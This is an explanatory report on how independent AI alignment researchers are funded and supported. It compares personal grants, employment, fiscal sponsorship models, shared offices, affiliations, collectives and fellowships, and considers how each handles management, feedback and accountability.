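# Between independent alignment research and employment: fiscal sponsors, shared offices, affiliations, collectives and fellowships

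## What an employer supplies and what a solo researcher goes without

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. Experimental work includes training language models and testing them for dangerous abilities, or looking inside them for the mechanisms behind a behaviour. Theoretical work includes studying what it means for a system to be an agent with goals. AI safety is a wider term that also covers work on misuse, security and policy.

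AI companies pay for their own safety teams, governments fund bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities employ professors who work on safety. Philanthropy funds much of the rest of the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts giving by the largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), at $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Sums of that size go mainly to organizations. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several funders had committed that amount to it during 2025.

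Less money goes to people who work alone. An independent researcher chooses their own research questions and lives on grants or savings, with no employer directing the work. Nobody seems to have a good count of them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. But the estimate comes from listing organizations and estimating the staff of each, so it leaves out people without an organization, except for the very few who are listed individually. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the result measures employment at AI safety organizations rather than the size of the field, and the author agreed.

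MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with senior mentors, has given figures on its alumni's careers, but they don't show how many work independently. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that 80% of the 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He included some independent researchers on grants in that figure, but did not say how many. MATS also ran a survey in the third quarter of 2025, but the published results have no category for independent work. The 123 respondents chose to take part, which favours the successful. The results are also inconsistent. One table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, while the summary below it gives "50–80%+".

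Grant counts allow a rough guess at the number of solo researchers. By Manifund's figures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a main source of personal grants, made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, though not all of them paid for a person's research time. That would fit a total in the low hundreds, compared with at least 1,100 people on staff.

### A year on a personal grant

John Wentworth's early career is an example of solo alignment research. He quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, spent about a year trying different things, settled on alignment and the theory of agency, and received his first grant in late 2019. By 2021 he was earning about $90,000 a year and setting his own research agenda. He spent about a day writing a grant application and got a decision in about a month. He published most of his work on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and had never been to graduate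 school.

Wentworth warned that self-employed researchers had to work out for themselves what to do, what to prioritize and what to aim for. He thought alignment was well suited to people with no commitment to an existing agenda, because it lacked the shared framework of an established science. For the same reason, newcomers had to put a lot of effort into explaining why their problem mattered and why their tools might work, or they would get neither money nor useful engagement. They also had to seek out criticism, since experienced researchers ignored most posts that they did not find promising and were much more likely to respond to a direct request.

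Steven Byrnes took a safer route into independent research. He kept an industry job and wrote about alignment in his free time for around a year, then applied to the LTFF, which turned him down but told him what was missing. The rejected application circulated among other funders, and one made him an offer some months later. Byrnes had no special attachment to working alone, but he did not want to move to another city, which ruled out the alignment organizations.

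The funding behind both stories has since changed. The LTFF closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including the managers' other work and the legal complexity that some grants, including those to individuals, created for the charity that housed the fund. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still takes applications from individuals and typically gives less than $150,000, but EA Funds said in its launch announcement that the field is short of organizations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organization.

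BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* give a fair idea of what a new independent researcher can expect in late 2026. The application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. Grants run from $20,000 to $200,000, and the 84 awarded so far average about $63,000. Under the agreement, the grantee is neither an employee nor a contractor, so they must work out and pay any tax themselves. A grantee who finds a full-time job returns any remaining money.

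Someone who wants a full year's living from BlueDot now takes on much more reporting than the phrase "independent researcher" suggests. BlueDot expects a short weekly update on what the grantee produced, what evidence came in and what changed in their thinking. It also holds check-ins to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and it wants a report at the end. Smaller sums are quicker to get. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* go up to $20,000, with a 15-minute form and a decision in about five days.

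### A year on staff

Employees receive a salary, which at the AI companies is very large. Kidd thought a junior software engineer on a safety team there might earn around $350,000, and guessed, without inside data, that many people at middle level and above earn over a million. Nonprofit salaries vary widely. He estimated that most roles at METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, pay above $300,000, and that research scientists at FAR.AI earn roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he said FAR.AI might have raised its pay since. Wentworth's earnings from grants in 2021 were close to the bottom of the FAR.AI range.

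In exchange, the employer has a large say in what the employee works on. At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations most wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. Fewer had openings for people with a new agenda. Most of those interviewed expected such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Staff who build safety methods into a company's products have even less freedom, because a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions.

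An employee also has a manager, but that manager may have little time for them. Kidd described people at OpenAI with 10 to 20 direct reports, and one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. According to the interviews by MATS Research, senior researchers can each supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organizations prefer to hire people who need hardly any. Many employees probably don't get an hour of a senior colleague's attention every week, which matters when comparing employment with solo work.

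### What an employer bundles together

Employment is convenient partly because one party supplies so many different things on one set of terms. The table separates them.

| Function | On staff | On a personal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home and payroll | A contract, a regular salary, tax handled at source in many countries | Self-employment; the researcher deals with tax and insurance |
| Workplace | A desk, equipment, sometimes computing power and unreleased models | Home or a rented desk; computing power out of the grant |
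| Colleagues | People nearby who work on related problems | Forums, conferences and personal contacts |
| Criticism | Colleagues see plans and drafts in the ordinary course of work | The researcher has to ask for it |
| Management | A manager with a duty to help | Self-management, perhaps with a funder's check-ins |
| Reputation | The employer's name, and references from known people | The researcher's own published work |
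| Power to redirect or dismiss | The employer holds it | Nobody holds it in full; a funder can stop paying |

Having a legal employer can matter a great deal in daily life. In France, for instance, self-employment makes it harder to rent a flat or get a loan. For one alignment researcher there, a nonprofit received the grant money, handled the taxes and declarations, and provided an employment contract.

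Reputation is hard to build alone because it depends on having colleagues. According to MATS Research, the strongest evidence in hiring is that someone trusted has worked directly with the candidate, which counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A researcher who has spent two years working alone may have good papers but nobody who can give that kind of reference.

Most of what an employer supplies helps the researcher, but the power to redirect or dismiss is a power over the researcher. Funders have a weaker form of it. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, publicly withdrew a grant recommendation to Wentworth. According to Manifund, the fund's stated reason was that it found public statements by Wentworth objectionable and contrary to its values. An earlier grant had already been paid, so the decision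 affected only future money. A funder can generally refuse the next payment, even for reasons unrelated to the research, but it does not normally tell a grantee to switch research questions at short notice.

### Flexibility, management, feedback and accountability

Most of the argument about independent work turns on four things that people easily run together.

Flexibility is the say a researcher has over question, method, pace and collaborators. It is not the same as self-employment. A tenured professor has a lot of flexibility despite being on a university's payroll, while a freelancer who runs experiments to a client's specification has very little. Similarly, Wentworth did not count people as fully independent if they were technically self-employed but followed a mentor's direction.

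Management is regular help with priorities, plans and obstacles from someone who has a duty to give it. If a researcher has lost three weeks to a software fault, a manager would ask whether the experiment needs that software at all, and ask again the following week. A manager can do this even if they know too little about the subject to judge the eventual result. A friend who offers the same advice once over lunch is helping but not managing, because the friend has no duty to follow up.

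Feedback is informed criticism of the content of the research. A colleague who points out that a draft is missing a control experiment gives feedback but doesn't hold the author to account, because the author can still publish the draft unchanged.

Accountability means having to answer for the use of time and money to someone who can impose consequences. A grants officer can hold a researcher to account without understanding the research, for example by withholding the second half of a grant until the accounts and a progress report arrive.

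One person can supply more than one of these. A good doctoral supervisor, for example, provides management, feedback and some accountability in the same meeting. Flexibility is the most likely to shrink when someone adds the others, and how much the researcher loses depends on who makes the final decision. A weekly update takes about an hour of the researcher's time. A check-in on whether to narrow the plan reduces flexibility only slightly more if the researcher decides, but much more if the funder does. People disagree about whether researchers who go without management and feedback do worse work as a result.

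### Between the two ends

An intermediate structure supplies some of what an employer supplies without taking over the choice of research. Alignment researchers use five main kinds:

- In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and controls money for a project that has no charitable status of its own.
- A shared office gives desks and company to people who work for different organizations or for none.
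- Affiliation gives a researcher a recognized tie to an organization without a place on its regular staff.
- A research collective is a group of researchers who work together as peers without a common employer.
- A fellowship cohort is a group that a programme selects together for a paid research period with a fixed end, usually with mentors; in summer 2026 MATS offered 12 weeks, a $15,000 stipend and a research manager for each fellow.

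These arrangements overlap. MATS, a fellowship programme, began under a fiscal sponsor, and by Kidd's account it set up its own charity only when it had grown too big for the sponsor.

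## The argument that freedom and supervision can be combined

The case for intermediate structures rests on four premises:

1. Many solo researchers produce less than they could because they lack management, feedback and accountability.
2. Employment would cost them a choice of direction that is worth keeping.
3. Other bodies can supply an employer's functions separately.
4. A body with no authority over the research agenda can still hold a researcher to account.

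The argument needs all four premises. If solo researchers lose little by working alone, they don't need a structure. If their choice of research direction isn't worth much, they would do better to take a job. If either of the last two premises is false, an intermediate structure can still offer a desk and some company, but it can't do much of what a manager does.

### Whether solo researchers lose output

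Most of the evidence that researchers lose something by working without supervision is testimony. In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) drew on his own experience and many conversations to guess at how a typical solo project goes. A funder approves a plausible plan, and the researcher makes some early progress before hitting obstacles. The researcher narrows the project, finds it still too ambitious, and turns to a small subquestion. Then the grant runs low, and the researcher publishes something unfinished, gets a few kind comments and moves on dissatisfied. A supervisor might have urged them to abandon the project much earlier. Hobbhahn also thought that some people excel on their own.

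*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months of work on a grant from the LTFF. The author loved the freedom but found it hard to decide when to change direction, and had nobody to say whether a day's work was enough. The author worked at home for the first month and took a desk in a local office for the second, which made a big difference. Colleagues there gave quick feedback and made it easier to take breaks.

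Few numbers are available. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public traces of 23 grants, totaling about $804,000, at least two years after the fund made them. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and that six had gone worse. He found too little to judge the other six, which had received over a third of the money. The 11 successes make up 48% of all the grants, or 65% of those he could assess. He also followed up on some grantees and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

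These figures are weak evidence about solo research because the grants included funding for a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere had no comparison group of employees. His most useful observation is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This is consistent with inexperienced people needing more support, but it would also be true if experience helps in any setting.

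Staff at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, have made the most direct argument that organizations raise productivity. Asked whether a funder should support an organization like theirs or pay researchers directly, one staff member said their research would be worse if they worked independently. They could count on good feedback from at least half a dozen colleagues, and usually on help when they got stuck. They had given up some independence but thought the guidance more than made up for it. They expected most researchers to be much more productive in such an organization. A colleague added that it would be very hard to improve early in a research career without experienced people nearby.

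These are employees arguing that their employer should be funded, and most of them had chosen that way of working. The mechanism they describe is still plausible. A researcher who can ask six informed people about a draft will catch more mistakes than one who has to find a reader on a forum.

The opposite view came up in an online discussion about whether donors should fund people or organizations. One participant mentioned the common belief that most people do worse alignment research when they are independent. Another replied that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organizations. The second participant conceded that many independents never make much progress and that organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but argued that much of this output did more harm than good.

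The two sides disagree less than it seems. Suppose that seven out of ten independents produce nothing useful, two do decent work and one does excellent work, while ten employees all do decent work. The employees would be more productive on average, but the best work would come from an independent. The reply also described Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center as very small organizations, with teams of three or four people. Their researchers had colleagues and an employer, so their success is better evidence for small groups than for working alone.

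Many solo researchers probably do lose output, although nobody has measured how much. This testimony can't show whether support would rescue some of the seven without making the exceptional one more ordinary, and the closest controlled studies are from other fields.

### Whether the choice of direction is worth keeping

Some people want to choose their own direction more than almost anything else in a job. John Wentworth wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that the right sort of person would see having to set their own agenda as a very big advantage. A funder needs another reason to pay for this freedom, namely that employers would choose worse directions or too few of them.

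The reply in the discussion about funding people gave such a reason. Its author thought that jobs at AI companies had led many former alignment researchers into what was basically capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, and that academics had drifted the same way or begun to chase prestige. In the author's view, people in organizations who no longer knew how to approach a hard problem tended to end up doing machine-learning engineering. The author's one example was a promising researcher at a company who was writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. The author thought this was better than capabilities work, but it was not the research that had seemed promising.

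All this is one person's impression, but people with inside experience have described milder versions of the same pressure. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers would avoid projects they expected to be refused permission to publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that this would be harder now.

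When Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute, he thought that most of the technical safety work he cared about fitted better in a company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he calls that a bad take. Some research needs full access to the most capable models, and people who have that access easily come to see such research as the important part. Irving thinks that this, along with shared preferences and some groupthink, keeps the companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. His remedy is more independent organizations, and he is starting a nonprofit himself, but a field with a wide variety of organizations could still give each employee little choice.

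Leaving an employer does not guarantee independence of mind. Transformer describes a field where researchers and funders live and work in the same few places, so a small number of ideas can dominate. A solo researcher also still has to please funders. One independent researcher considered settling into a narrow specialism, where papers come faster and funding would be more stable, but decided that financial and social incentives and the apparent promise of published directions would already draw enough people there. The researcher then had to hope that grantmakers would make allowances for the lower output.

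A job can even offer more freedom than a grant. One Rethink Priorities employee expected that a grant would tie them to a topic and a deadline. Their employer let them drop a question that proved intractable or expand one that looked promising. A generous grant would avoid this problem, but many grants pay for a specific project.

Hobbhahn has questioned how many people need this freedom. In his 2022 advice he pointed out an apparent paradox: institutions often want to hire people who can set a good agenda and carry it out, and people who can't are unlikely to do good independent research. He thought there were exceptions, notably people whose agenda no existing group would take on, with Wentworth as his main example.

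Hobbhahn argued that the field needed more organizations, though he admitted he was biased because he had just founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. He guessed that the number of people who could contribute was two to 20 times the number of places for them. He saw independent research as only a stopgap, because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and because most people find working in a team more productive and more fun. He thought a new organization that failed would do little damage, since its staff could move elsewhere.

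Hobbhahn suggested an intermediate step toward a new organization, in which two to five people would work together for about half a year on independent funding, and expand if they worked well together and found a good agenda. Funders who were wary of a new organization might be more willing to fund such a group. He also thought that people without an agenda could spend a first year replicating or extending other people's work.

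In research on industrial laboratories, Yang, Criscuolo and Sharapov's *Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes* distinguishes strategic autonomy, the freedom to choose the problem, from operational autonomy, the freedom to choose how to solve it. Earlier work had linked operational autonomy to creativity, but the paper describes the effects of strategic autonomy as underexplored. According to an older argument about careers in such laboratories, supported only by preliminary data, technical staff should start with more freedom to choose their methods than their problems, and gain freedom over problems as they develop.

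That would make choosing one's own direction most valuable to experienced people with an unusual agenda. A newcomer who has no agenda yet may give up very little by taking a job or joining a mentor's project. The premise is true of some solo researchers and probably false of many others.

### Whether an employer's functions come apart

Some of an employer's functions are easy to separate from the rest. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a former grantee describes having to pay his own social insurance, take time off for accounts and taxes, and save for periods without income. Another organization can handle accounts and payroll without knowing anything about alignment. The two-month trial showed that a desk can be provided separately just as easily.

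Stable income is much harder to supply. Grantmakers don't like to pay far in advance, and they often want to see results from one grant before they approve the next. Results, applications and payments all take time, so a researcher can easily spend months not knowing whether there will be a gap in funding. *My trial period* describes an unsuccessful application for further funding, after which the researcher signed up to deliver food while waiting for other answers. Desks and payroll services don't solve this problem, because it comes from the length of the grant.

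Feedback can be only partly separated from employment. The half-dozen readers at Rethink Priorities were easy to get because they already shared an employer, a set of methods and an agenda that they had largely set together. An outsider has to learn the background first and has less reason to make the effort. Somebody has to pay for management, but it doesn't have to be an employer. MATS already pays research managers who don't set the direction of the work.

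Relying on many sources of support also has drawbacks. A researcher with a fiscal sponsor, a desk in a shared office, an affiliation and a weekly peer group has four relationships to maintain, and perhaps nobody sees all of their work.

Starting an organization can be worse. One founder closed a small company for automated safety research in 2026 after about 18 months, two splits with cofounders and an investment of $125,000. The founder often ran the organization, did the research engineering and built the computing infrastructure alone, while also raising money. Very little of the work seemed ready to show anyone, so outside criticism came late. The founder later thought independent funding with a loose affiliation might have been better.

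### Accountability without control of the agenda

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as requiring people to explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them and pass judgement, as well as impose consequences.

Intermediate structures have difficulty supervising researchers without limiting their freedom. To hold a researcher to account, a body must be able to withdraw something the researcher wants, such as money, a desk or the use of its name. A researcher who fears losing it will try to guess what the body likes. If a funder is known to prefer experiments, a theorist with four months of money left has a strong reason to propose one, even though nobody has asked for it. On this view, a body that can do more than advise has some power over the research agenda, even if it doesn't want any.

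Defenders can reply that a funder or host can base consequences on how the researcher worked, without choosing the question. It can ask whether the researcher did the work, tested the riskiest assumption early, showed drafts to competent critics and wrote up what failed. It can stop paying someone who did none of this and keep paying someone who honestly reported that an idea didn't work. Hobbhahn recommends that researchers set themselves a similar standard by committing from the start to publish an answer to their research question, even if the answer is a list of things they tried without success.

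A light form of this combination already exists. In January 2026 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, published *Understanding trust project update*, mainly because the funding platform Manifund had nudged him to report on his project. He listed the year's results, including two papers and a project with four mentees, and admitted that he had been bad at producing the videos he had hoped to release and had only just begun to upload them. Manifund had no say in his research questions, but its reminder still led him to report a failure publicly. However, he already had funding for 2026, and the worst likely consequence of a poor report was that donors would give less for 2027. He also had an established record. A reminder might do much less for someone who was stuck and ashamed of it.

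The reply is more convincing for checks on effort than for checks on progress. Almost anyone can check whether a researcher has kept to a plan. Only someone who knows the subject can judge whether six months of failed proofs were a sensible use of time, and people who know the subject usually have opinions about which questions are worth asking. Because the field has so little agreement on method, they may mistake their dislike of an approach for a lack of progress.

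According to the older argument about industrial laboratories, most of them had this backwards, because they promised staff freedom to choose problems and then controlled how they worked. An intermediate structure could make the same mistake if it lets researchers choose their question and then demands detailed weekly plans.

A body without formal authority over a researcher's agenda can still hold the researcher accountable, but this puts some pressure on the researcher's choices. The body can reduce that pressure by stating its tests in advance and by asking people with different views to judge progress. Longer grants also help because the researcher is judged less often.

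### A researcher whose agenda has stalled

Suppose a researcher has a one-year grant to develop a mathematical theory of how goals form in a neural network. After six months, the central proof has failed three times. She has narrowed the problem twice and now spends most days reading papers and improving her notes. The table shows who could notice that she may be stuck, who could tell her and who could act on it.

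| Arrangement | Who could notice | Who could say so | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grant, working alone | She could; the funder, if it holds check-ins | A friend or reader, if she asks | The funder, by refusing further money |
| Employment | Her manager and colleagues | Her manager, as a duty | Her manager, by changing her project |
| Fiscal sponsorship | The sponsor sees spending, not necessarily research | Nobody has a clear duty to | The sponsor has legal control of the money, but may have no view on the research |
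| Shared office | People at nearby desks | The same people, if they feel free to | The host, by taking back the desk |
| Affiliation | Researchers at the host, if they see her often | The same researchers | The host, by ending the affiliation |
| Research collective | Peers at regular meetings | Any of them | Peers can stop collaborating, but don't pay her |
| Fellowship cohort | Her mentor and research manager | Both, as part of their role | The programme, by refusing an extension |

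Employment is the only arrangement in which one person, the manager, is well placed to notice a problem with the research, has a duty to raise it and can change the work the next day. The drawback of that speed is that the manager may move the researcher to an engineering project with more certain results, which is how people in organizations leave hard problems, according to the reply about funding people. The field then loses a theory that may have been one good idea away from working.

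A fellowship comes closest to employment, but a 12-week programme would end before the stall had lasted six months. The problem would show up in an extension phase or after she had left.

In several of the other arrangements, the people who could notice a problem have no power to act on it. Her peers might know by the third month, while the funder, who has that power, learns about it from a final report. But her peers may not need power. A peer at the next desk can ask her the question Hobbhahn suggests, how likely it is that further exploration would change the final decision about a project, and she may well drop the proof herself. If she doesn't, a funder could let her keep her question but still make her answer for the time, by offering three more months on condition that she first shows the failed proofs to two competent critics.

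### What AI agents change

AI agents now give solo researchers some of the help they used to lack, especially with experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of agents had outperformed human researchers on a well-specified alignment problem. In an August follow-up, Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception. Their best method outperformed experienced researchers' ideas and remained effective on a model 4.5 times as large. A person on a grant who can pay for the computing may now be able to run a large set of experiments without an organization.

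He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The One-Person Laboratory Should Be a First-Class Unit of Evaluation* that the smallest efficient research unit is shrinking in parts of AI research. One person with AI agents can search the literature, write code, run experiments and prepare results without handing work between colleagues. The hard parts then become choosing the objective, checking the output and deciding what is fit to publish. They don't claim that such a laboratory beats a good small team, and they don't measure the effect. They also take seriously the objections that team members pass on unwritten knowledge and correct each other's mistakes, and that mentorship could decline if institutions cut back on training.

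If AI agents reduce the work of carrying out research, they strengthen the case for letting capable people choose their own questions. But agents also make it easier to spend six months producing polished results on a bad question. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a 2026 research agenda, warns that people can spot obvious errors in agents' output but often miss subtle ones, and that the volume of output from many agents can overwhelm them. A researcher working alone has no colleague to share the checking.

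An AI model can also criticize a draft, but the author controls how harsh it is. In an interview with Wiblin, the alignment researcher Neel Nanda recommended prompts that discourage flattery, such as telling the model that a friend has asked for brutal honesty, or even that the user hates the person who wrote the draft. Wiblin wondered whether this worked too well. The criticism may be excellent, but the author has to judge which version to believe.

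Accountability is the function that agents change least. He et al. call the person in charge of a one-person laboratory accountable, meaning that one identifiable human decides what to release. Bovens would also require that person to answer to somebody. He et al. propose something similar, with conferences and outside auditors checking a few important claims, rerunning the experiments and asking which results the researcher withheld. These checks would test published claims but might never reach a project with nothing to publish. The researcher with the failed proof could have an agent read her notes every Friday and ask whether to continue, but she can switch it off unless its reports also go to a peer or a funder.

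## Fiscal sponsorship

Fiscal sponsors are charities that receive and control money for projects without charitable status. They serve many fields besides alignment research, including artists, community groups and medical fundraisers in the United States. The law firm Adler & Colvin points out that the term has no single legal definition, so two researchers who each say they have a sponsor may have very different arrangements.

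Researchers need sponsors mainly because some funders, most commonly private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts), will give grants only to public charities. In the United States, that means organizations exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. *Fiscal Sponsorship* (Takagi, 2016) explains that a foundation that funds anyone else must follow complex rules for checking the recipient and faces stiff penalties for breaking them. A researcher could found a charity, but that is a lot of work for a project that may last one year.

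### From the funder to the researcher

Suppose a foundation wants to pay for a year of one person's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The researcher approaches a sponsor, which checks that the work fits its charitable mission, asks where the money will come from and decides whether it can take on another project. The two sign an agreement that covers fees, spending, reports and how either side can end the arrangement. The foundation then makes its grant to the sponsor. The sponsor takes its fee and records the rest as restricted, which means it may use the money only for the project's purpose.

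How a fiscal sponsor handles a grant depends on the model of sponsorship. The usual labels come from a book by the lawyers Greg Colvin and Stephanie Petit. In Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the sponsor keeps the money, puts the researcher on its payroll and pays directly for expenses such as computing or travel. In Model C, or pre-approved grant sponsorship, the sponsor makes a second grant to the researcher or to an organization the researcher has set up. It may pay in advance or, to control spending more tightly, reimburse expenses afterwards.

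The fees in this comparison come from Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a 2025 guide from its business law clinic.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's status | The sponsor's employee | The sponsor's grantee, self-employed or working for a separate body |
| Owner of the project and its results | The sponsor | The grantee |
| Liability | The sponsor bears it | The grantee bears it, but the sponsor must make sure that its grants serve a charitable purpose |
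| Reporting | The sponsor keeps the accounts and files the returns | The grantee handles their own taxes and reports their spending to the sponsor |
| Usual fee | 10–15% | 4–9% |

Under Model A, according to Takagi, the person who brings the project gives up all ownership and control of it, and keeps only the right to enforce, change or end the agreement and to have the project moved to another qualified sponsor. US copyright law also normally gives an employer the rights to what its staff write as part of their job. This rarely matters for a paper that anyone can read online, but it could matter for software or a dataset that the researcher wants to take along, so the agreement should cover these rights.

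A researcher under Model A is also no longer formally independent, because the sponsor employs them and has the legal right to direct their work. They can still choose their own questions, but only because the sponsor doesn't use that right.

### Why the sponsor must keep control

American donors can deduct a gift to a charity from their taxable income, but not a gift to a private person. If a sponsor simply forwarded a gift to a researcher, it would be a "mere conduit". The donor would in effect have given the money to the researcher and couldn't deduct it. To avoid this, the sponsor has to receive the money as its own, for its own charitable purposes, and decide for itself how to use it.

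The sponsor therefore needs variance power, which is the power to send the money somewhere else as long as it still serves the same purpose. Takagi says that sponsors have a business reason not to use it except in egregious circumstances. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog, a Model C sponsor might withhold funds if the grantee has broken the agreement or if the sponsor has reasonable cause to believe that the money will go to something that isn't charitable. A sponsor that checks too little can lose its own tax exemption if a project misuses the funds.

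The same rule means that a Model C researcher who asks a donor for money must do so as an agent of the sponsor, for the project's purposes. If the researcher raised the money for themselves, the sponsor would again be a conduit.

A sponsorship agreement gives the sponsor complete discretion over the money, which may alarm a researcher reading one for the first time. The researcher can't negotiate that clause away, because without it the donor would lose the tax deduction. Adler & Colvin describe a purely administrative service, Model F, in which the provider keeps the books and writes cheques as the client directs. But the client must already be a charity, so an individual who needs a charity to receive a grant has to accept the sponsor's control.

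### A $100,000 grant and a change of topic

On a $100,000 grant, a sponsor's fee of 5% leaves $95,000 for the project, and a fee of 10% leaves $90,000. Under Model A, that money has to cover the employer's share of US payroll tax, which is 7.65% of salary. If the researcher spends nothing on computing, travel or benefits, their salary before income tax is about $88,200 or $83,600. The extra cost of having a sponsor is the fee, because a self-employed researcher would also have to pay the employer's share of payroll tax. In return, the sponsor handles the accounts and tax filings.

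Suppose that after five months the researcher wants to switch from interpretability to studying how AI agents bargain with each other. Under Model A the sponsor can refuse, because the project is legally the sponsor's programme and the researcher is its employee. The Northeastern guide gives the example of a community garden: if the sponsor dislikes the direction the garden is taking, the sponsor's board can change it as it sees fit. If refused, the researcher could resign or ask to move the project to another sponsor.

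Under Model C, the sponsor can't order the researcher to continue with interpretability, because it doesn't run the project. But it can refuse to pay the rest of the grant if the new topic falls outside the grant agreement. Without an amendment, the topic quite likely will, because Model C agreements typically don't allow grants for general support and so have to name a purpose.

A change of topic may need the funder's consent under both models. It would if the funder gave the money specifically for interpretability, because the sponsor has to respect that restriction. If the money was for AI safety research in general, a Model A sponsor could approve the new topic itself, and a Model C sponsor could amend its agreement. The wording of the funder's grant letter may therefore matter more than the choice of model, and a researcher who expects to change direction should ask for broad wording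 before the funder signs.

Any charitable sponsor would have to refuse some changes to a project. It can't let the project campaign for a candidate or spend charitable money on a product that mainly enriches the researcher, and it can put only limited effort into influencing legislation. Moving from one alignment question to another raises none of these problems. A sponsor with no opinion about bargaining would probably check the grant letter, write to the funder if necessary and agree to the change.

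### Sponsors for alignment researchers in 2026

Ashgro, a US charity specializing in AI safety projects, is the clearest option for an individual. Ashgro's *FAQs* gives two examples of a strong candidate, an independent technical researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy organization. Ashgro generally uses Model A and hires the project lead as an employee. It charges 5% to 10% of the project's revenue, which is low for Model A. It works with people in most countries. Staff handle the accounting, legal and tax work, and a web portal shows how much money remains. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* lists several larger clients, including the research organizations Apart Research and Timaeus.

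Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and governance, also sponsors a handful of outside teams. It charges about 7% of what the project spends and promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* doesn't rule out individuals but sets a minimum annual expenditure of $100,000. The average BlueDot career grant, about $63,000, would fall well short. Even the $100,000 grant in the example would qualify only if the sponsor's fee counted as expenditure.

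Rethink Priorities, a think tank, runs a sponsorship programme for new and growing initiatives. Fees typically start at 14%, or $14,000 on a $100,000 grant. Projects can get help with recruitment, visas and events as well as payroll and accounts. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the programme had supported 15 projects by the end of 2025, with direct costs totalling $19.7 million. That is an average of about $1.3 million per project, far more than one person's research grant. A solo researcher would be paying for services designed for organizations that hire staff.

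*Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, lists other sponsors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative mostly helps research groups, especially at universities. Players Philanthropy Fund is a general sponsor with more than 600 projects, and Beacon offers sponsorship and administrative help to researchers who work on catastrophic risks. Another version of *Founder Toolkit* adds the AI Alignment Foundation, which offers independent researchers grants and sponsorship. LISA, a shared office in London, plans to sponsor new organizations.

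Individuals therefore have some choice, but they usually need existing funding or good prospects of getting it. Even on Ashgro's payroll, a researcher's salary lasts only as long as the grant.

### Legal control without research supervision

The sponsor is legally in charge, but sponsors describe projects as directing their own work. Convergence lists the tasks it handles and those the project handles, with research first on the project's list. In a call for new projects, Rethink Priorities (2023) said that founders keep their autonomy and decision-making authority, while the sponsor provides operational support and fiduciary oversight (making sure that people use the money properly).

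These descriptions are compatible with the law because a sponsor can delegate. Takagi says that a sponsor should first look into the project's leaders and their plans, then monitor its operations. But the sponsor is checking whether the project serves a charitable purpose and follows the rules, and bad research can do both. A finance officer will notice a $400 flight without a receipt, but probably not a gap in a proof or three months spent on a question nobody needs answered.

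Under Model A, a sponsor could legally tell the researcher with the failed proof to stop, but it would have no reason to look at her work while her budget was on track. Sponsorship makes her accountable for how she spends money, but it provides hardly any management and no feedback on her research. Rethink Priorities offers a little more than most sponsors, including support with goal-setting and performance reviews. However, it offers this support as training for managers, and a solo researcher has no manager.

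Fees help explain why sponsors supervise so little. At 10% of a $100,000 grant, a sponsor has $10,000 a year to cover payroll, accounts, insurance and legal advice. Takagi notes that small projects often cost a sponsor more than they bring in. Regular meetings with someone who understands the research would cost much more. Researchers who value flexibility most benefit from a sponsor that doesn't look closely at their work.

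In 2023 Alexandra Bos, the founder of Catalyze Impact, advertised for a cofounder to help build the organization, which would offer independent alignment researchers more than fiscal sponsorship. It would formally hire researchers who already had funding, to reduce their paperwork and give them an institution's name for their CVs. It would also help others raise money, match researchers with mentors, run a peer network, and coach people to stay productive. Bos wanted to help people who had finished a programme such as MATS but couldn't find a research job, and who might be good at research but not at fundraising or managing themselves.

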